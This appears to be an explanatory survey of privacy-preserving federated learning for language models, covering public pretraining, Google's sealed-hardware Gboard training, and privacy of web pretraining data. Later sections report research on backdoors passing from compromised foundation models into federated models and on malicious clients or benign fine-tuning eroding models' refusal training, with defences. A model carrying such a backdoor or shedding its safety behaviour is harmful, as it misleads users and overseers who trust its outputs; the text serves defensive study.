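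### Public pretraining under a fixed budget

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Can Public Large Language Models Help Private Cross-device Federated Learning?*, compared pretrained with random starting weights. They trained models small enough to fit on a phone to predict the next token in Stack Overflow posts. Each client was one user, and 100 clients took part in each of 1,600 rounds. The pretraining text was the news-like part of C4, which had no explicit overlap with the posts. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with δ = 10⁻⁶.

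| Privacy budget | Random start, final | Pretrained start, round zero | Pretrained start, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 1.77 | 20.48 | 16.94 | 27.27 |
| ε = 18.71 | 24.45 | 16.94 | 30.13 |

The pretrained model under the strict privacy budget beat the randomly initialised model under the loose one. Pretraining added 6.8 points under the strict budget and 5.7 under the loose one, so it helped somewhat more with more noise. Part of this gain is unrelated to privacy, since Nguyen and colleagues found that pretraining also helps on Stack Overflow without noise. The private rounds still added about ten points to the pretrained model.

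The starting model also needs a vocabulary, and building one from users' text may use some of the privacy budget. Wang, Zhang and colleagues avoided this by using the tokenizer of LaMDA, a large Google language model, and accuracy rose. During pretraining, they also trained the small model to match the predictions of the two-billion-parameter version of LaMDA. With this training, using 1% of the public text matched or beat pretraining on all of it, and took about a day instead of a week.

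Pretraining on data that better matches what users type can reduce the number of private training rounds needed. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Public Large Language Models to Synthesize Data for Private On-device Applications*, used Google's PaLM 2 to select C4 passages on subjects people discuss on their phones, rewrite some as chats and invent other chats. A six-million-weight model pretrained on the result predicted 14.5% of American users' next words correctly before any federated training, compared with 11.8% for a model pretrained on ordinary C4. It then reached 17% accuracy in about 600 private rounds instead of 1,100. In India, the gain before federated training was smaller, from 4.4% to 5.3%, and accuracy during federated training was only comparable to the baseline's. The invented chats probably resembled American typing more closely than Indian typing.

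Wu and colleagues then used a privately trained model to select the public and synthetic text that looked most like real typing. This selection used no additional privacy budget because of the post-processing property. A new model pretrained on the selected fifth of the text scored 15.1% at round zero.

These starting weights all suited the task fairly well. In *On the Benefits of Public Representations for Private Transfer Learning*, Thaker, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested image tasks on which the pretrained model did badly at first, the hard case for domain mismatch. They used CLIP, a model trained to match web images to text, and privacy budgets from ε = 0.3 to 5. The table shows percentage accuracy without privacy.

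| Training | Tumour detection | Satellite images, 62 classes | Satellite images, 45 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (round zero) | 51.2 | 1.6 | 56.3 |
| All weights, random start | 78.2 | 19.7 | 41.9 |
| All weights, pretrained start | 82.5 | 58.2 | 93.6 |
| Last layer only, pretrained start | 83.5 | 42.1 | 91.7 |

Without privacy noise, training only the last layer scored 16 points lower than full fine-tuning on the 62-class task, a clear example of the signal shrinking. With privacy noise, last-layer training beat full fine-tuning on all three tasks. Starting from pretrained weights beat private training from scratch by up to 67%. These experiments used pooled data and protected single images, so they support the argument about noise but do not test federated training. None of the federated experiments here trained a model with billions of weights under client-level privacy.

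### Google's 2026 system for Gboard

In the systems described so far, phone owners have to trust that Google's server adds the noise. On 2 October 2026, Google Research announced a newer design that lets outsiders check this. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. It relies on trusted execution environments, which are sealed areas of a processor that keep data encrypted in memory and can prove which program is running.

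1. Google publishes the training program, and digital fingerprints of the software that will run it, in a public log.
2. A phone checks the log, encrypts its training data under a key tied to that program, and uploads the data.
3. A key service, which itself runs in sealed environments, releases the decryption key only to an environment running the published program. The keys expire after a set time.
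4. The program trains the model, adds the noise and releases only the protected result. The published code can include a limit on the total privacy loss.

Anyone can read the program and check that it adds the right amount of noise. Under the old system, phone owners could, with effort, inspect the software on their phones, but nobody outside Google could check the server. Google can still load parameters and processing rules for individual users' data while the program runs, without publishing them, though auditors can see from the code how it uses them. The guarantee also depends on the hardware, and Daly, Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that current sealed environments have known weaknesses.

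The training data now leaves the phone in encrypted form, which departs from the original idea of federated learning. In 2024, Google changed its definition of federated learning to focus on clients' control over their data and over the programs that may use it.

Collecting all the uploads in advance lets the program space out each phone's turns. In one English model, over 5,000 rounds, the most turns any phone took fell from eight to three, and the minimum gap between turns rose from 561 rounds to 1,822. To keep the zCDP privacy loss at 0.232, the new system needed a noise multiplier of 5.16, while the old one would have needed 9.54.

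In a live test with 3.5 million phones in each group, the best new model matched the production model on typing speed and on how often people changed the keyboard's suggestions. Its zCDP loss was 0.215, compared with 0.641 for the production model. With δ at one in ten billion, the conversion formula gives ε values of about 4.7 and 8.3, so the threefold drop in zCDP corresponds to less than a twofold drop in ε. Training took three weeks instead of two months.

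The models have at most 10 million weights. Daly, Xiao and colleagues expect that much larger ones may need GPUs inside the sealed environments. They do not specify the starting weights, but Xu and Zhang (2025), in *Synthetic and federated*, describe pretraining on web or synthetic text as the usual first step for Gboard's small models, so these models probably started the same way. Starting weights that don't depend on users' data use none of the privacy budget. But if the program loads them at run time, as it can other parameters, outsiders could verify that the typing data is protected without being able to inspect the starting weights.

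### Whose data the guarantee covers

Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022), in *Position*, object to calling a model private when the guarantee covers its fine-tuning data but does not protect the people whose words are in its pretraining data. Text on the web is accessible, but its writers may have posted it for a narrow purpose, and some of it went online without their knowledge.

Tramèr and colleagues' main example is Peter W., a real person whose telephone number GPT-2 could complete. He had included it in a report to the government years earlier. Suppose a company fine-tunes GPT-2 on its users' messages with a very strict privacy budget of ε = 0.1 and advertises the result as private. The model could still print his number, and the company could truthfully reply that the number was not in the data it had promised to protect. They think few people would accept this answer, and that such cases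 could damage trust in differential privacy where organisations apply it to all the data, as in a census.

Wu and colleagues at Google call a language model public if its training data contains no typing data from Gboard users, and they treat the privacy of the web text as a separate topic. Xu and Zhang, also at Google, add that the company screens for personal information at several stages. Screening reduces the risk, but a model that is public by this definition may still have been trained on personal information from the web.

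Tramèr and colleagues propose pretraining only on carefully curated text, such as Wikipedia, or on data whose owners have agreed to this use. Chen and colleagues pretrain on fractal images, which contain nobody's data, but language has no equivalent. Synthetic chats don't solve the problem either, because the model that generates them was trained on web data.

The most direct way to protect the pretraining data is to pretrain with differential privacy as well. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a Google model with one billion weights and a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 for its entire pretraining. The team gave the model the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They detected no memorised text, although every earlier Gemma model they tested had memorised some.

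This protection greatly reduces accuracy. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, VaultGemma scored 11.2%, against 39.8% for the ordinary Gemma 3 of the same size and 6.0% for a GPT-2 model from 2019. The team puts VaultGemma about five years behind non-private models.

The guarantee also protects sequences of 1,024 tokens rather than people. The pretraining mixture could include the same document up to seven times, and each copy counts separately. The standard bound for seven sequences is ε = 14, which allows the probability of an output to change by a factor of over a million. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) protects whole documents during fine-tuning, for cases where each document belongs to a different person. It is an open question whether a privately pretrained start also leaks less of the data that clients add later.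 *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) includes VaultGemma in its audit to examine this.

Tramèr and colleagues raise two further objections. First, researchers often test private fine-tuning on data that closely resembles the pretraining data. Every class in CIFAR-10, for example, also appears in ImageNet. Thaker and colleagues' results on tumours and satellite images answer this objection well, at least for images. Second, the best pretrained models are too large for a phone, so users must send their data to someone else's servers. Sealed environments reduce how much users must trust the server but require them to trust the hardware.

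### Flaws that every client inherits

Unlike random weights, a pretrained model may contain biases, memorised text and anything an attacker has planted, and the server gives the same copy to every client. Some flaws only make quality uneven. For example, Sant and colleagues' model was still weaker in Basque and Serbian after federated training.

A backdoor is a planted response that appears only when the input contains a particular signal. *Backdoor Threats from Compromised Foundation Models to Federated Learning* (2023) found that a backdoor can pass from a compromised model into a federated one without the attacker taking full part in the training rounds, and that existing federated defences do not detect it. Many of these defences look for clients whose updates differ from the rest, so they can miss a flaw that all the clients share. In *Foundation Models in Federated Learning* (2024),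 the backdoor entered through synthetic pretraining data and persisted as training converged.

Differential privacy doesn't solve this problem, because it limits the influence of each client, not that of the starting weights. The checks have to come before the first round. A group can choose a model whose developer documents its training data, confirm that its copy is identical to the published one, inspect any synthetic text and test the model on the uses that matter to its members. These tests can miss a behaviour if nobody knows the signal that triggers it.

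### Losing the safety training that came with the start

Developers train most chat models to refuse harmful requests. A federated project that starts from such a model inherits the refusals, but ordinary fine-tuning can weaken them. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) fine-tuned all the weights of safety-trained models on 100 harmless instructions. The models had complied with none of the harmful requests in a standard test before fine-tuning, but they complied with more than 52% afterwards, even when the instructions were those that conflicted least with the safety training.

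*Unforgotten Safety* (2025) found the same kind of damage to safety training in Llama 2 and Mistral after further training on school mathematics, sentiment labels or code. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out that filters for harmful text cannot easily prevent this, because the training examples are harmless. One explanation it reviews is that safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer and a small part of the weights, so a little further training can undo it.

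The risk is greater when some clients deliberately train on unsafe answers. In *Safe-FedLLM*, Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B across clients and scored its safety out of 100. With no malicious clients, the model scored 75.8 when trained on one ordinary chat dataset and 53.9 when trained on another, so the choice of harmless data also affects safety. With the first dataset, the score fell to 20.8 when 20% of clients were malicious and to 14.8 when 30% were.

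Seven established defences left the score between 11.4 and 20.6 in the three-tenths case. Before the federated run, Tao and colleagues trained a small classifier to recognise malicious LoRA updates. The server then gave suspicious clients less weight. The three versions of this method scored between 66.0 and 77.1, and the model's chat quality hardly changed. A classifier trained on known attacks may miss new kinds.

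Screening also requires the server to see each client's update. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic method that shows the server only the sum of the updates, so a project may have to choose between hiding individual updates and screening them.

A server can repair the averaged model after malicious clients have made it less safe. In *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (Ye, Chai and colleagues, 2024), such clients cut the share of safe answers by up to 70 percentage points, and six standard defences recovered at most 4 points. Fine-tuning the averaged model on the server for a few steps recovered up to 69 points. The training examples paired harmful requests with refusals and ordinary requests with helpful answers. A language model wrote them, so the method needed no client data.

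Clients can also help prevent the loss by training on safety examples. In a federated run without attackers, *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) gave each client 500 instructions, of which 15 (3%) were safety examples, and the model kept a safety score of 95. Safety examples can also protect weights that the server never sees, such as a private output layer or a second set of LoRA weights. The server cannot repair those weights, so each client has to test its own final model.
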